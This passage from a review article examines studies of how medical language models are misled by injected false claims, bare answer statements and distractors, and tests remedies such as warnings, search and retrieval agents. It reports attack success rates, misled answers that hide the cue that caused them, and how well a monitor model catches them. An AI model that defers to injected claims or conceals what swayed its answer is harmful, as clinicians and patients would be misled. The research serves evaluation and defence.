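The doubtful items are too few to explain the main result. If the same share of all items is faulty, and every faulty item counted as a successful attack, the attack success rate on the remaining items would still be about 42%, since (51.5 − 15.7) / 84.3 = 0.42. If we also discard every item without a clear falsehood, using the 73.0% figure, the rate is still about 34%. The true rate for sound items is probably higher than both figures, because models must have kept the right answer on some of the faulty ones.

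The review left out MedJourney, a fifth of the benchmark, because not all the reviewers read Chinese. The reviewers also saw the official answer before judging whether it was still correct for the altered question, which makes it easier to agree with. As with MedEinst, having doctors answer the altered questions without seeing the official answers would be a stronger check.

### What the serious-harm figure counts

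The same panel rated what could happen if someone acted on a model's response. In 34 of 89 cases (38.2%), the response was wrong, relied on the false claim and could cause serious harm. Most of the reviewed responses were already wrong, so 38.2% is not the chance that a false claim leads to a seriously harmful answer.

The responses came from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and at least 75 of the 89 (84%) were wrong. In the full benchmark, the same set-ups were wrong on only about 61% of a similar mix of questions with one false claim. A random sample would very rarely differ this much. Zhou and colleagues describe the sample as random, but they also describe correct responses as recoveries "after a clean-to-injected flip", which suggests they drew it largely from cases in which a model had already changed its answer.

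The severity also depends on how the ratings are combined. Two people reviewed 64 of the cases, and when they disagreed, Zhou and colleagues used the more serious rating. Counting a response in the worst category only when both reviewers put it there would lower that category's share from 38.2% to 20.2%. A rough correction for the excess of wrong answers lowers these figures to about 28% and 15%.

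Even 15% would be a serious problem if false claims were common in practice. The review is good evidence that misled answers can be harmful. But wrong answers can be dangerous without any misleading claim, and the panel did not rate ordinary mistakes for comparison, so the review doesn't show that misled answers are more harmful than other wrong answers.

### When deference is reasonable

A model may be right to change its answer after reading a guideline. Guidelines summarise more research than a single doctor could read, and they may change after a model's training ends. Hospitals also have local protocols that are not in the training data. Developers add such documents to a model's input so that it will follow them, which would be pointless if it relied only on its training.

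How much a model should defer to a source depends on how reliable each is. Suppose a model that is right 80% of the time disagrees with a colleague who is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that only the colleague is right is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the chance that only the model is right is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so the colleague is more than twice as likely to be right. If the model were right 95% of the time and the colleague 80%, the model should keep its answer.

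In the single-claim version of MedMisBench, the source is always wrong, so the best strategy is to ignore everything added to the question. A model that did this would have an attack success rate close to zero, but it would also ignore a genuine warning that a drug is unsafe for the patient. All tests of whether a model holds its answer have this limitation, but it matters more here because real guidelines are usually right.

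The objection is strongest for claims that a model can't check. A mandatory local protocol may be medically odd and still describe what staff at that hospital must do. The objection is much weaker when the question contains everything needed to find the answer. In MedQA-Followup, one question concerns a hepatitis outbreak with 125 cases and five deaths, so the case fatality rate is 5 / 125 = 4%. MedGemma-27B calculated this correctly twice, then chose 25% because the follow-up message mentioned an answer checker that expected that option. The message also warned that the checker could be wrong.

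*When Helpfulness Backfires* also suggests that models' errors aren't always due to a lack of knowledge. In its tests, models often complied with requests for illogical medical content even when they had the knowledge needed to recognise the flaw.

### Right and wrong advice from clinicians

A test can distinguish useful deference from harmful deference only if the advice is sometimes right. Lopez, Everett and colleagues ran such a test in March 2026, using 61 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, 2026). They tested eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, at various levels of reasoning, for a total of 21 set-ups.

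Each model read a case with no notes, with an expert's notes, or with misleading notes, and listed possible diagnoses and next steps 20 times under each condition. The expert's notes listed several diagnoses, including the correct one. The misleading notes omitted the correct diagnosis and suggested next steps that an inexperienced doctor might propose. Each model was told to analyse the case independently and not to copy the clinician.

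The expert's notes raised models' chance of listing the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, and the improvement was significant in all 21 set-ups. The misleading notes lowered it by an average of 5.4 points, with a significant drop in 14 set-ups. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points. Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing, so a model can read a colleague's incomplete notes without dropping diagnoses it would otherwise have listed.

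On these averages, reading clinicians' notes would improve a model's accuracy as long as the notes included the correct diagnosis more than about 21% of the time (5.4 / 25.8). But a more accurate model isn't necessarily more useful to the clinician. It may add little by repeating a correct diagnosis the clinician has already considered. Clinicians who missed the diagnosis most need an independent opinion, yet most set-ups became less likely to provide the correct answer after reading those clinicians' notes.

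The misleading notes were also much milder than the claims in MedMisBench. They left out the right diagnosis but contained no claim that it was wrong and no invented rule against it. This may be why the average loss was only 5.4 points, although the models and the task also differed.

The models repeated harmful next steps more often. Of the suggestions that clinicians judged could lead to death, GPT-4o repeated 77.8% in at least one of its 20 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning repeated 11.1%. The average across all set-ups was 32.1%, but only 5.3% of these suggestions appeared in more than half of a model's runs. The 32.1% is a worst case, because it counts suggestions that appeared in only one of 20 runs.

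In another experiment, Lopez and colleagues let the model choose a final diagnosis and then had a simulated clinician argue against it. The clinician argued for the correct diagnosis if the model was wrong, and for a plausible wrong one if the model was right. A model that judged the arguments well would usually change a wrong answer and keep a correct one.

| Model | Changed a wrong answer to the right one | Changed a right answer to the wrong one |
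|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| Qwen3-80B, without reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3-80B, with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% |

Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o agreed with the clinician almost regardless of whether the clinician was right. Reasoning made GPT-5 far more resistant to wrong arguments, but also led it to reject nearly three-quarters of the right ones. This change would look like a clear improvement on a benchmark made only of false claims. Its effect on patients depends on how often the clinician is right when the clinician and the model disagree.

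Rational deference can't explain how the most compliant models behaved. GPT-4o gave up a correct diagnosis 88.8% of the time even when the case findings contradicted the clinician's alternative. Still, the quality of the alternative affected most models' answers. In 20 of the 21 set-ups, they accepted a plausible wrong diagnosis more often than a poor one.

When a clinician argued for a wrong answer instead of just asserting it, GPT-5 without reasoning was misled more often and Claude Sonnet 4.5 less often. GPT-5 abandoned a right answer 45.7% of the time with an argument and 16.5% without one, while Claude did so 42.9% of the time with an argument and 73.9% without one. Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may examine an argument critically but treat a bare assertion as a clinician's authoritative judgment. If so, asking clinicians to explain their advice would make Claude harder to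 mislead but GPT-5 easier to mislead.

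## What happens in the model's reasoning when a cue misleads it, 2026

A model might give the same wrong answer because it missed the deciding finding, identified the finding but misjudged it, or adopted an answer that somebody had stated. In 2026, several groups tried to distinguish these causes by studying what models write before and alongside their answers.

### Errors on paired cases

Chen and colleagues sorted the errors that GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B made on MedEinst into three types. In "blindness", the changed finding never appears in the model's written reasoning. In "underthinking", the finding appears, but the model keeps the familiar diagnosis without properly testing it. In "overthinking", the model explains the finding away, sometimes by inventing a mechanism to fit it to the familiar diagnosis. Suppose the man with the swollen knee had rhomboid crystals and the model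 still diagnosed gout. Its reasoning would leave out the crystals in a case of blindness, but might attribute their shape to his diuretic in a case of overthinking.

GPT-5's errors were 35% blindness, 43% underthinking and 22% overthinking. These are almost certainly shares of all its errors, because they add up to 100%. If so, GPT-5 mentioned the finding in 65% of its errors, and about two-thirds of those were underthinking (43 / 65). Chen and colleagues, however, describe the underthinking and overthinking figures as shares of only the cases in which GPT-5 acknowledged the finding.

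GPT-5 also did the sorting, and human experts who checked a subset largely agreed with its labels. OpenAI doesn't release GPT-5's full reasoning, which is a more serious problem because a label of blindness describes only the explanation users can see. Chen and colleagues conclude that strong models "literally filter out" unexpected evidence as they read a case. The explanations can't establish this, because a model may take a finding into account without mentioning it.

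The labels also depend on the old diagnosis being wrong. In case 100473, a model that took the past blood clot into account and still chose a collapsed lung would count as underthinking or overthinking, even though that diagnosis remains plausible.

Adewuyi and colleagues analysed 113 failures on MamaBench. In 55 of them (48.7%) the model missed critical information, in 36 (31.9%) it reasoned too little, in 12 (10.6%) it got a fact wrong, and in 10 (8.8%) it overthought the case. They don't identify the model, define the categories or explain who did the sorting, so the figures are only a rough guide. Still, missed information and too little reasoning account for about four-fifths of the errors in both analyses.

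### Five versions of each question

To find out what a cue does, researchers need to change the cue and compare the results. Linzmayer and Elhadad, of Columbia University, did this in September 2026 with 8,627 MedMisBench questions. They gave each question to three models in five versions. For the knee case, the added sentences might be:

- nothing
- a false medical claim: "Needle-shaped crystals are a sign of pseudogout."
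- a bare statement of the same wrong answer: "The correct answer is B."
- a true medical claim: "Needle-shaped crystals are a sign of gout."
- a bare statement of the right answer: "The correct answer is A."

The sentence always came after the options. Within each question, the claims and statements had the same source (a patient, an authority or none). Two of the models, R1-14B and the larger gpt-oss-120b, are open, so researchers can read the full reasoning traces these models write before answering. OpenAI shows only the final answer of the third model, GPT-5.4.

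| Model | Chose the suggested wrong option: no cue | False claim | Bare statement | Accuracy: no cue | False claim | Bare statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 12.0% | 62.8% | 73.4% | 47.4% | 19.6% | 13.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.1% | 42.6% | 62.3% | 66.4% | 42.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.2% | 21.5% | 48.6% | 78.1% | 65.3% | 44.0% |

The bare statement misled every model more often than the false claim did. The gap was widest for GPT-5.4, the most accurate of the three, which the bare statement misled more than twice as often. A model that knows more medicine can more easily recognise a false claim about crystals, but "The correct answer is B" contains no medical claim to check, so the model can test it only by solving the question and trusting its own result.

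GPT-5.4's response to a named option depended on who named it. An authority's bare statement made the model 71 percentage points more likely to choose that option, and an unattributed one made it 53 points more likely, but a patient's statement added only 4 points. If the effect came only from reading the option's letter, the patient's statement should have had a large effect too.

Part of this deference may be reasonable. An unattributed "The correct answer is B" after a list of options looks like an answer key, and answer keys are usually right. When the claim or the statement was true, all three models chose the right option more than 88% of the time. The closest equivalent in a hospital is probably a mistaken diagnosis that staff copy from one note to the next until it looks like established history.

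Linzmayer and Elhadad found that the false claims from MedMisBench overturned about half as many of GPT-5.4's correct answers as they had in the original benchmark. Their study used a different prompt and left out two of the benchmark's five question sets, so the size of the effect depends partly on how researchers present the claim.

### What traces and answers mention

If a model always mentioned the cue that misled it, a doctor reading the answer would have a chance to notice the mistake. Linzmayer and Elhadad checked for such mentions in responses to 1,153 questions with unattributed cues, where the false claims misstate what a finding means. GPT-4.1 judged whether each reasoning trace and each answer mentioned the cue. A person without clinical training independently labelled 100 of these texts and agreed with GPT-4.1 on 97.

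The two open models mentioned the cue in 81% to 98% of their reasoning traces. The answers were much less informative. The last two columns of the table cover only answers that did not mention the cue.

| Model | Answers that omit the false claim | Answers that omit the bare statement | Misled, among answers omitting the claim | Misled, among answers omitting the statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
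| R1-14B | 10% | 73% | 9% | 88% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 54% | 93% | 15% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52% | 87% | 2% | 61% |

When GPT-5.4 was given a bare statement naming a wrong option, 87% of its answers did not mention the statement, and 61% of those answers chose that option. So about 53% of all its answers in this condition chose the option named in the statement without mentioning the statement.

False claims had the opposite pattern. GPT-5.4 was misled in only 2% of the answers that left the claim out, and about 95% of its misled answers repeated the claim. This suggests that the model usually accepted the claim as fact and gave it as a reason.

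GPT-4.1 applied a different standard to each kind of cue. It counted a false claim as mentioned if the model restated it, even as its own knowledge. It counted a bare statement only if the model referred to having been given an answer. An answer that "mentions" a false claim may therefore give a doctor no sign that the claim came from outside the model, so the doctor would have to recognise that it is false.

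### Moving part of a trace to a question without the cue

A cue can influence a trace that never mentions it. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes several ways this could happen outside medicine. A cue might lead to plainly illogical reasoning, affect mainly the beginning or end of a trace, or create a slight bias that builds up from sentence to sentence. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by stopping the trace at different points and having the model continue it many times.

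Linzmayer and Elhadad used this method on 40 of R1-14B's traces, 20 with false claims and 20 with bare statements. In all 40, the model had chosen the suggested wrong option without mentioning the cue. They used only questions on which the cue raised the rate of that wrong answer by more than 20 points, as measured over ten runs with the cue and ten without. They then worked through each trace in four steps:

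1. They cut the trace after a certain number of sentences and kept the beginning.
2. They placed this beginning after the same question without the cue, as if the model had written it there.
3. They had the model continue from that point 30 times and counted how often it chose the wrong option.
4. They repeated this with a cut after every fourth sentence, up to the end of the trace.

The model can no longer read the cue in these continuations, so if it picks the wrong answer more often, the retained part of the trace must be the cause. If the first third of a trace leads to the wrong option half the time, the cue had already influenced the reasoning by then, even though the text never mentions it.

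The rate at which the model chose the wrong answer typically reached 50% about 35% of the way through the trace with false claims, and 72% of the way through with bare statements. Averaged over all positions, the model chose the wrong option 56% of the time with text from the false-claim traces and 24% with text from the bare-statement traces (these figures are medians across traces). False claims therefore seem to change how the model interprets the case from early on. Bare statements have little effect on most of the reasoning, and the model turns to the stated answer near the end.

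A second set of 40 traces, in which R1-14B had resisted the cue without mentioning it, gave a similar result. Linzmayer and Elhadad placed the beginnings of these traces after the question, with its cue still present, and measured how quickly the wrong answer became less common. Its rate fell to 50% after 29% of the trace when the cue was a false claim, and after 55% when it was a bare statement. With the whole trace in place, the typical rate was 3% with a false claim and 28% with a bare statement. So R1-14B could resist a stated answer throughout its reasoning and still sometimes adopt it when it gave its final answer.

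The study has no matching results for traces written without a cue. R1-14B may usually settle on an answer late, whether or not it has read a cue, so the late rise with bare statements could be normal. This would less easily explain the early rise with false claims, but nobody knows how early that rise is compared with ordinary reasoning.

The 40 traces are also unusual because they don't mention the cue. On the questions used to study disclosure, 88% of R1-14B's misled traces did mention it, and no one has yet applied the method to such traces. R1-14B is a small model, and a larger one could behave differently.

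### Whether another model can detect the influence

Linzmayer and Elhadad also tested whether a monitor, a second model that checks the first, could recognise misled answers. The monitor, GPT-4.1 mini, received the question without its cue, plus either the trace or the answer. It rated from 0 to 100 the likelihood that something outside the case had influenced the result. The table gives the share of misled answers it caught when the threshold was set to wrongly flag 5% of ordinary responses. In the guided version, its instructions also listed signs of outside influence, such as a conclusion that goes further than the reasoning supports.

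| What the monitor read | Caught without guidance | Caught with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b's trace | 46% | 78% |
| R1-14B's trace | 18% | 41% |
| R1-14B's answer | 18% | 32% |
| gpt-oss-120b's answer | 9% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4's answer | 11% | 19% |

With guidance, the monitor caught more than three times the share of cases when it read gpt-oss-120b's reasoning trace instead of its answer. GPT-5.4's trace might be just as useful, but outsiders can't read it. When there was no cue, the monitor gave similar scores to right and wrong answers, so it wasn't simply flagging wrong answers.

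The guided results are probably too optimistic. Linzmayer and Elhadad wrote the guidance after studying misled traces from the same data. The monitor also had a clean copy of the case, which made it easier to spot a claim that isn't in it. A hospital system might have only the version that already contains the mistake.

False alarms could also be a problem in practice. Suppose cues mislead the model in 20 of 1,000 answers. A monitor that catches 78% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980 would give about 16 correct warnings and 49 false ones, so about three-quarters of its warnings would be wrong.

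### Diagnosing before the evidence is complete

These tests give the model the whole case at once, but a doctor usually receives findings over hours or days and has to decide when there are enough. Deciding too soon is called premature closure, which researchers have studied in doctors. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, May 2026) tested five leading models for it. When the right option was removed from 500 MedQA questions, the models still picked one of the remaining options 55% to 81% of the time. GPT-5.5 picked a wrong option far less often in a similar test, so the rate probably depends a good deal on the model and its instructions.

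In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) split 1,035 cases into pieces that the model reads one at a time. They report that accuracy fell by up to 23.3% when striking evidence came early and led models to commit to an answer too soon.

*Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduced MEDEVM in September 2026, with 1,050 cases made from published case reports. Each case has ten possible diagnoses and is divided into findings, 25.6 on average, in the order of the original report. Feng, Lu and colleagues also marked the point in each case at which the evidence becomes sufficient. After every finding, the model either waits for the next one or gives a diagnosis, which it can't change. The model is instructed to wait until the evidence rules out every other diagnosis on the list.

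Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 independently marked the first finding that makes this possible. Feng and colleagues kept only the cases in which all three models chose the same finding, which on average was about the twenty-first. Five graduate students with medical backgrounds reviewed 200 cases, and a majority approved 94% of them. When the students chose the finding themselves, their choices typically varied by about one finding.

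Feng and colleagues tested nine models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning. They counted a diagnosis as early if it came before the marked point. They measured accuracy only on cases in which the model gave a diagnosis.

| Model | Early, without reasoning | Early, with reasoning | Accuracy, without reasoning | Accuracy, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.1% | 99.7% | 10.9% | 11.3% |
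| Qwen3-14B | 78.6% | 99.7% | 30.5% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.3% | 99.6% | 59.2% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 49.7% | 99.6% | 55.4% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 41.0% | 94.9% | 70.2% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.6% | 94.1% | 72.9% | 36.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.6% | 97.3% | 70.5% | 28.5% |

With extended reasoning, all seven models diagnosed early in at least 94% of cases. Accuracy fell sharply in six of them, and the seventh, Qwen3-8B, was already close to the 10% expected from guessing. The marked point may be slightly off in some cases, but this can't explain the early diagnoses. When Feng and colleagues allowed diagnoses up to two findings early, the models were still too early in 85.5% to 98.4% of cases.

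This is surprising, because reasoning usually improves accuracy on complete exam questions. Perhaps a model that reasons about an incomplete case tends to work towards the best available diagnosis, then gives it instead of waiting. Feng and colleagues found that after the Qwen models had written their reasoning, they assigned almost all the probability to one diagnosis, which was usually wrong. But once a model has named a diagnosis in its reasoning, it is very likely to repeat it, so these probabilities may be a poor measure of how certain it was beforehand.

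Lack of knowledge explains only some of the early mistakes. Feng and colleagues took cases in which models without extended reasoning had given a wrong diagnosis early, then showed each model the findings up to the marked point in a fresh conversation. The models then ranked the right diagnosis first in 49% to 78% of these cases, depending on the model. They could often recognise the disease but had stopped before reaching the evidence they needed.

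Other models waited too long to diagnose. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and two Kimi models gave no diagnosis in 31% to 37% of cases, even after reading every finding. In a later comparison in the same paper, Claude Opus 4.8 diagnosed early in only 11.3% of cases but gave no diagnosis in 59.8%. These rates may not be very stable. Kimi K2.6 diagnosed early in 17.0% of cases in the main test and 49.6% in the later comparison, and Feng and colleagues don't explain the difference.

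### Reordered findings

Feng and colleagues also shuffled the findings that come before the marked point. The model has the same information by that point in either order, yet the final outcome (the diagnosis given or the failure to give one) changed in 29.0% to 52.9% of comparisons.

Much of this change probably occurs because models diagnose early, so the order determines which findings they have read by then. A model that stops after eight findings will have read a different eight in each version. Among pairs in which the model reached the marked point both times, the outcome changed in only 3.6% to 20.6%. Some of those changes may also reflect general instability, since reassigning the letters of the ten diagnoses changed 9.7% to 28.8% of outcomes across all cases.

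### Misleading findings after the evidence is sufficient

In one MEDEVM case, a 34-year-old woman has been unable to conceive. X-rays show that dye injected into her womb has reached her large bowel. The right diagnosis is a fistula (an abnormal passage) between a fallopian tube and the bowel. Feng and colleagues added to the case that her cervix is inflamed, with a pus-like discharge. This supports a different option, chronic cervicitis, but an inflamed cervix can't explain dye in the bowel.

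The test used 318 cases, each with a weak and a strong version of an added finding, both supporting the same wrong diagnosis. When the finding came just after the marked point, the strong version lowered the share of cases in which the model's final ranking put the right diagnosis first by 3.9 to 17.9 percentage points more than the weak version did. The models therefore gave the new finding too much weight, even though earlier evidence had already ruled out the diagnosis it supported.

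The model could reasonably raise the probability of cervicitis somewhat, because the added finding is real evidence for it. The woman could have both conditions, but the model has to choose one. Its mistake is ranking cervicitis above the only diagnosis that explains the dye.

For this test, Feng and colleagues supplied the findings without letting the model stop, because a model that had already given its diagnosis would otherwise never read a finding added late. They then measured the probability of each diagnosis. When the misleading finding came early and models could stop, the strong version lowered final accuracy by 1.0 to 26.7 points more than the weak one. The gap was smallest for Qwen3-8B, but only because it usually answered before either version could have much effect.

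### Missed evidence, misjudged evidence or deference

Deference best explains the effect of bare statements, because they contain no medical evidence to misjudge and GPT-5.4 largely ignored them when they came from a patient. R1-14B's traces turn towards the stated answer late, which also fits this explanation, but this is weaker evidence than the effect of the source because the control is missing.

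False medical claims seem to mislead models mainly by making them misjudge the evidence. A misled model usually repeats the claim, which appears to affect its reasoning early. Deference also contributes, because a model may accept a claim only when it comes from a guideline. The late additions in MEDEVM are clearer examples of misjudgment because they are findings about the patient and nobody states an answer.

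In MedEinst's paired cases, nobody suggests an answer, so an error means the model either missed the changed finding or misjudged it. GPT-5 mentioned the finding in about 65% of its errors, which suggests it misjudged the finding in most of them, if MedEinst's official answers are right. The other 35% could be either kind of error. Researchers could test this by deleting the changed finding from the trap case. If a model gave each diagnosis just as often without it, the finding had probably played no part in the answer.

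## Attempts to make models resist misleading cues, 2025–2026

A method that helps a model ignore a joke could also make it miss a finding that changes the diagnosis, and a method that makes it examine every detail more closely could lead it to take the joke seriously. Researchers have mostly tested each method for only one of these errors, on the kind of case they designed it for.

### Instructions to ignore irrelevant text

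The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt, but Vishwanath and colleagues found that telling models to ignore irrelevant information made no significant difference on MedDistractQA. Hong and colleagues tried adding "Feel free to ignore irrelevant conditions in the problem description" on the harder MEDQA-TD, and the accuracy of three small models changed by about half a point or less.

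Such an instruction helps only if the model can identify the irrelevant sentence and answer without using it. Hong and colleagues tried two methods that separate these steps. In one, the model first judges whether each sentence is relevant, then answers with those judgments included in the prompt. Compared with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, this method lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 5.5 points on MEDQA-TD and by 0.7 to 8.0 points on the original questions.

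In the other method, the model rewrites the question without the unrelated material, then answers from the rewritten version alone. Qwen3-8B kept the distractor sentence in almost nine out of ten rewrites and gained only 2.8 points on MEDQA-TD. Llama 3.1 8B usually removed it and gained 15.0 points. Phi-4, a somewhat stronger model, removed it about nine times in ten and gained 16.1 points.

A model that rewrites a question before starting on the diagnosis may delete an odd but important finding. This can't have happened often in the tests by Hong and colleagues, because accuracy on the original questions changed by less than a point for all four models. But the findings in most exam questions fit together well, and the study includes no trap cases, which would be a harder test.

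### Warnings about false claims

Zhou and colleagues tried a more specific warning on 600 MedMisBench questions. They told the model that the added medical context might be false, outdated, irrelevant or misleading, and that it should ignore anything that conflicted with the case or with accepted medical knowledge.

| Model | Attack success rate, no warning | Attack success rate, warning | Baseline accuracy, no warning | Baseline accuracy, warning |
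|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 62.3% | 48.3% | 85.3% | 81.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium reasoning | 39.0% | 28.5% | 77.3% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 67.5% | 57.4% | 47.7% | 49.7% |

The warning lowered the attack success rate by 10.1 to 14.0 percentage points. Gemini still changed nearly half of its correct answers to wrong ones, even though the prompt had described the trick in advance. Its accuracy on the original questions also fell by 3.8 points. The warning may have caused this drop by making Gemini more suspicious, but it could also be chance, since Claude's baseline accuracy on the same 600 questions differed by 4 points between two experiments without a warning.

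The true benefit may be smaller than the table suggests, because the published figures are inconsistent. If Gemini answers 81.5% of the original questions correctly and keeps 51.7% of those answers, it must get at least 42.1% right when the false claims are present. Its published accuracy is 38.3%. Claude's figures have the same problem. Another comparison in the paper tested Qwen on the same questions and claims without a warning and found an attack success rate of 61.3%. Against that baseline, the warning lowered the rate by only about 4 points.

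Zhou and colleagues tested whether the warning makes models reject true information along with false. When the added text contained a claim for every option, including a true sentence about the right one, the warning raised accuracy by 3.5 to 6.0 points. The models therefore didn't discard everything, but the true sentence supported the answer that the case already pointed to.

Zhou and colleagues did not run a harder test, in which an added true sentence changes the answer, such as a real allergy to the drug that the model would otherwise choose. Given the warning to rely on "the original clinical facts", a model might dismiss the allergy as another invented contraindication.

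### Searching the web

Zhou and colleagues also gave two Gemini models a search tool. The models had to plan, search, open pages, check that the sources supported their answer, and cite them. With search, the attack success rate for a single false claim fell from 81.5% to 16.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 78.3% to 40.7% for the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

These rates come from only 93 questions, all from Humanity's Last Exam, and the models answered few of them correctly even before seeing the false claims. The false claims overturned 22 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 27 correct answers without search and 5 of 31 with it. For Flash-Lite, the counts were 18 of 23 without search and 11 of 27 with it. The improvement is too large to be chance for Pro, the stronger model, but its size on ordinary medical questions is unknown.

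The models don't seem to have just found the answers online, because each solved only four more of the original questions with search. It is less clear how much the search itself helped, since the procedure also made the models check their work. Asking them to plan and verify without a search tool would have shown how much search added.

Search works best for checking general medical claims. A model could find out that needle-shaped crystals are a sign of gout, not pseudogout, but it could not use search to check an invented protocol at a particular hospital or a false statement about the patient. Search gives a model no reason to disregard a surprising finding. For example, looking up rhomboid crystals should lead it to pseudogout. However, Zhou and colleagues did not test this with cases in which a new finding changes the answer.

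### EA-RAG: separate queries for single findings

Ordinary retrieval handles paired cases poorly. A retrieval system converts the case and each reference passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and picks the passages whose embeddings are most similar to that of the case. The cases in a MamaBench pair share nearly all their words, and Adewuyi and colleagues put the similarity of the two cases' embeddings at about 0.94, where 1 is the maximum. The system therefore returns almost the same passages for both, and the changed finding has little effect on what the model reads.

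Their remedy, EA-RAG (evidence-anchored retrieval-augmented generation), works in three stages:

1. A small model lists the details in the case, such as the patient's age, the severity of the illness, risk factors, and reasons to avoid a treatment.
2. The system retrieves five passages in the usual way and measures how well they cover each detail. A detail's coverage is its highest similarity to any of the five. If this is below 0.6, the system asks how that detail changes the management of the condition, and adds up to three more passages.
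3. The main model reads the case and the passages, with instructions to consider every detail, match the diagnosis to the severity, and check for contraindications. It must form its own view of the case before consulting the passages, and it may overrule them.

Suppose a jaundiced newborn is A positive and the mother is A negative. A query on the whole case would mostly return general passages about jaundice in newborns, while one about how the mother's blood group changes management should return passages about rhesus disease.

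With EA-RAG, Claude Sonnet 4.6's pair failure rate fell from 25.8% to 20.3%, and its baseline accuracy stayed almost the same. It solved the control case but failed the trap case in 46 pairs without EA-RAG and in 36 with it. A difference of ten pairs out of 217 could be chance. Testing this requires knowing how many pairs got better and how many got worse, which Adewuyi and colleagues don't report.

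They tested the parts of the system separately on GPT-4o. The table counts pairs, except in the last column.

| GPT-4o with | Both solved | Only control solved | Only trap solved | Neither solved | Pair failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval, five passages | 94 | 61 | 36 | 26 | 39.4% |
| The same, plus the coverage check | 94 | 61 | 37 | 25 | 39.4% |
| The same, plus the instructions | 101 | 62 | 35 | 19 | 38.0% |
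| Full EA-RAG | 107 | 60 | 32 | 18 | 35.9% |

GPT-4o solved the control case but failed the trap case in 60 pairs with the full system and 61 with ordinary retrieval. Its pair failure rate fell because it solved more control cases, 167 instead of 155, and also solved the matching trap case in most of the additional pairs. This improvement looks more like better diagnosis in general than resistance to a familiar answer.

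Adewuyi and colleagues conclude that retrieval quality is the main bottleneck, but their results suggest that the instructions matter about as much. The instructions alone account for 8 of the 12 extra control cases and 7 of the 13 extra pairs solved. They based the instructions on their analysis of failures on MamaBench, so the system may do less well on cases they haven't studied.

The paper also concludes that ordinary retrieval does not help with paired cases, but it compares GPT-4o with retrieval to different models without it, and gives no score for GPT-4o without retrieval. Ordinary retrieval may even have done harm, since GPT-4o's baseline accuracy was 77.4% with two passages and 71.4% with five.

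EA-RAG is unlikely to suppress a surprising finding because it is designed to look up each one, and paired cases test this directly. It is more likely to give an irrelevant detail too much weight. If the case mentioned that a neighbour's dog has arthritis, the system might retrieve a passage about arthritis and pass it to a model instructed to consider every detail. Adewuyi and colleagues have not tested EA-RAG with distractor sentences or false claims.

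### ECR-Agent: scoring the evidence for each diagnosis

Chen and colleagues designed ECR-Agent (evidence-based causal reasoning agent) for MedEinst. It is a program that calls one model, Qwen3-32B, many times to work through a case:

1. The model names five possible diagnoses. Separately, it lists the patient's findings and marks each as present, absent or not mentioned.
2. For each diagnosis, the program searches medical databases for evidence that would separate it from its rivals, and the model judges whether the patient's findings match or conflict with that evidence.
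3. The program then works backwards from each diagnosis to the findings it would lead a doctor to expect. If one is missing, the model rereads the case to look for it. If it still can't find it, the diagnosis receives a penalty.
4. The model chooses a diagnosis after reading the scores, the evidence, its own first impression and similar cases from an earlier training stage.

The score of a diagnosis is

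score = w₁ × matches − w₂ × conflicts − w₃ × missing findings

where the three w's are weights. Take the knee case with rhomboid crystals and set every weight to 1. Gout matches the hot knee, the beer and the diuretic, conflicts with the crystals, and lacks the needle-shaped crystals a doctor would expect, so its score is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. Pseudogout matches the knee and the crystals, so its score is 2. The right diagnosis wins.

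If the man also had a brother with gout and a previous attack in his big toe, gout would score 3 and rank first, even though the crystals still rule it out. The formula counts findings regardless of how decisive each one is. Larger penalties for conflicts would help, and the final choice doesn't depend on the score alone, but many ordinary background details can still outweigh a single surprising finding.

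ECR-Agent lowered Qwen3-32B's trap rate from 43.5% to 33.8%. But it also solved far more control cases, so the lower rate applies to more pairs. The table gives the outcomes as shares of all pairs, calculated from the published rates.

| Outcome | Qwen3-32B alone | With ECR-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Solved both cases | 11.9% | 24.2% |
| Solved the control case, then repeated its diagnosis | 17.5% | 23.5% |
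| Solved the control case, then made another mistake | 10.9% | 21.8% |
| Failed the control case | 59.8% | 30.5% |

ECR-Agent solved twice as many pairs as the model alone, but it also fell into the trap more often, in about 1,260 of the 5,383 pairs compared with about 940. Its pair failure rate was 65.2%, only five percentage points lower than the model's.

Chen and colleagues also tested MDAgents, an existing system in which several copies of a model take different roles and debate the case. It solved only 29.7% of the control cases. When it solved one, it failed the corresponding trap case 65.2% of the time, the same rate as ECR-Agent. The comparison gives little evidence that ECR-Agent is especially resistant to traps, although the control cases MDAgents solved may have been unusually easy.

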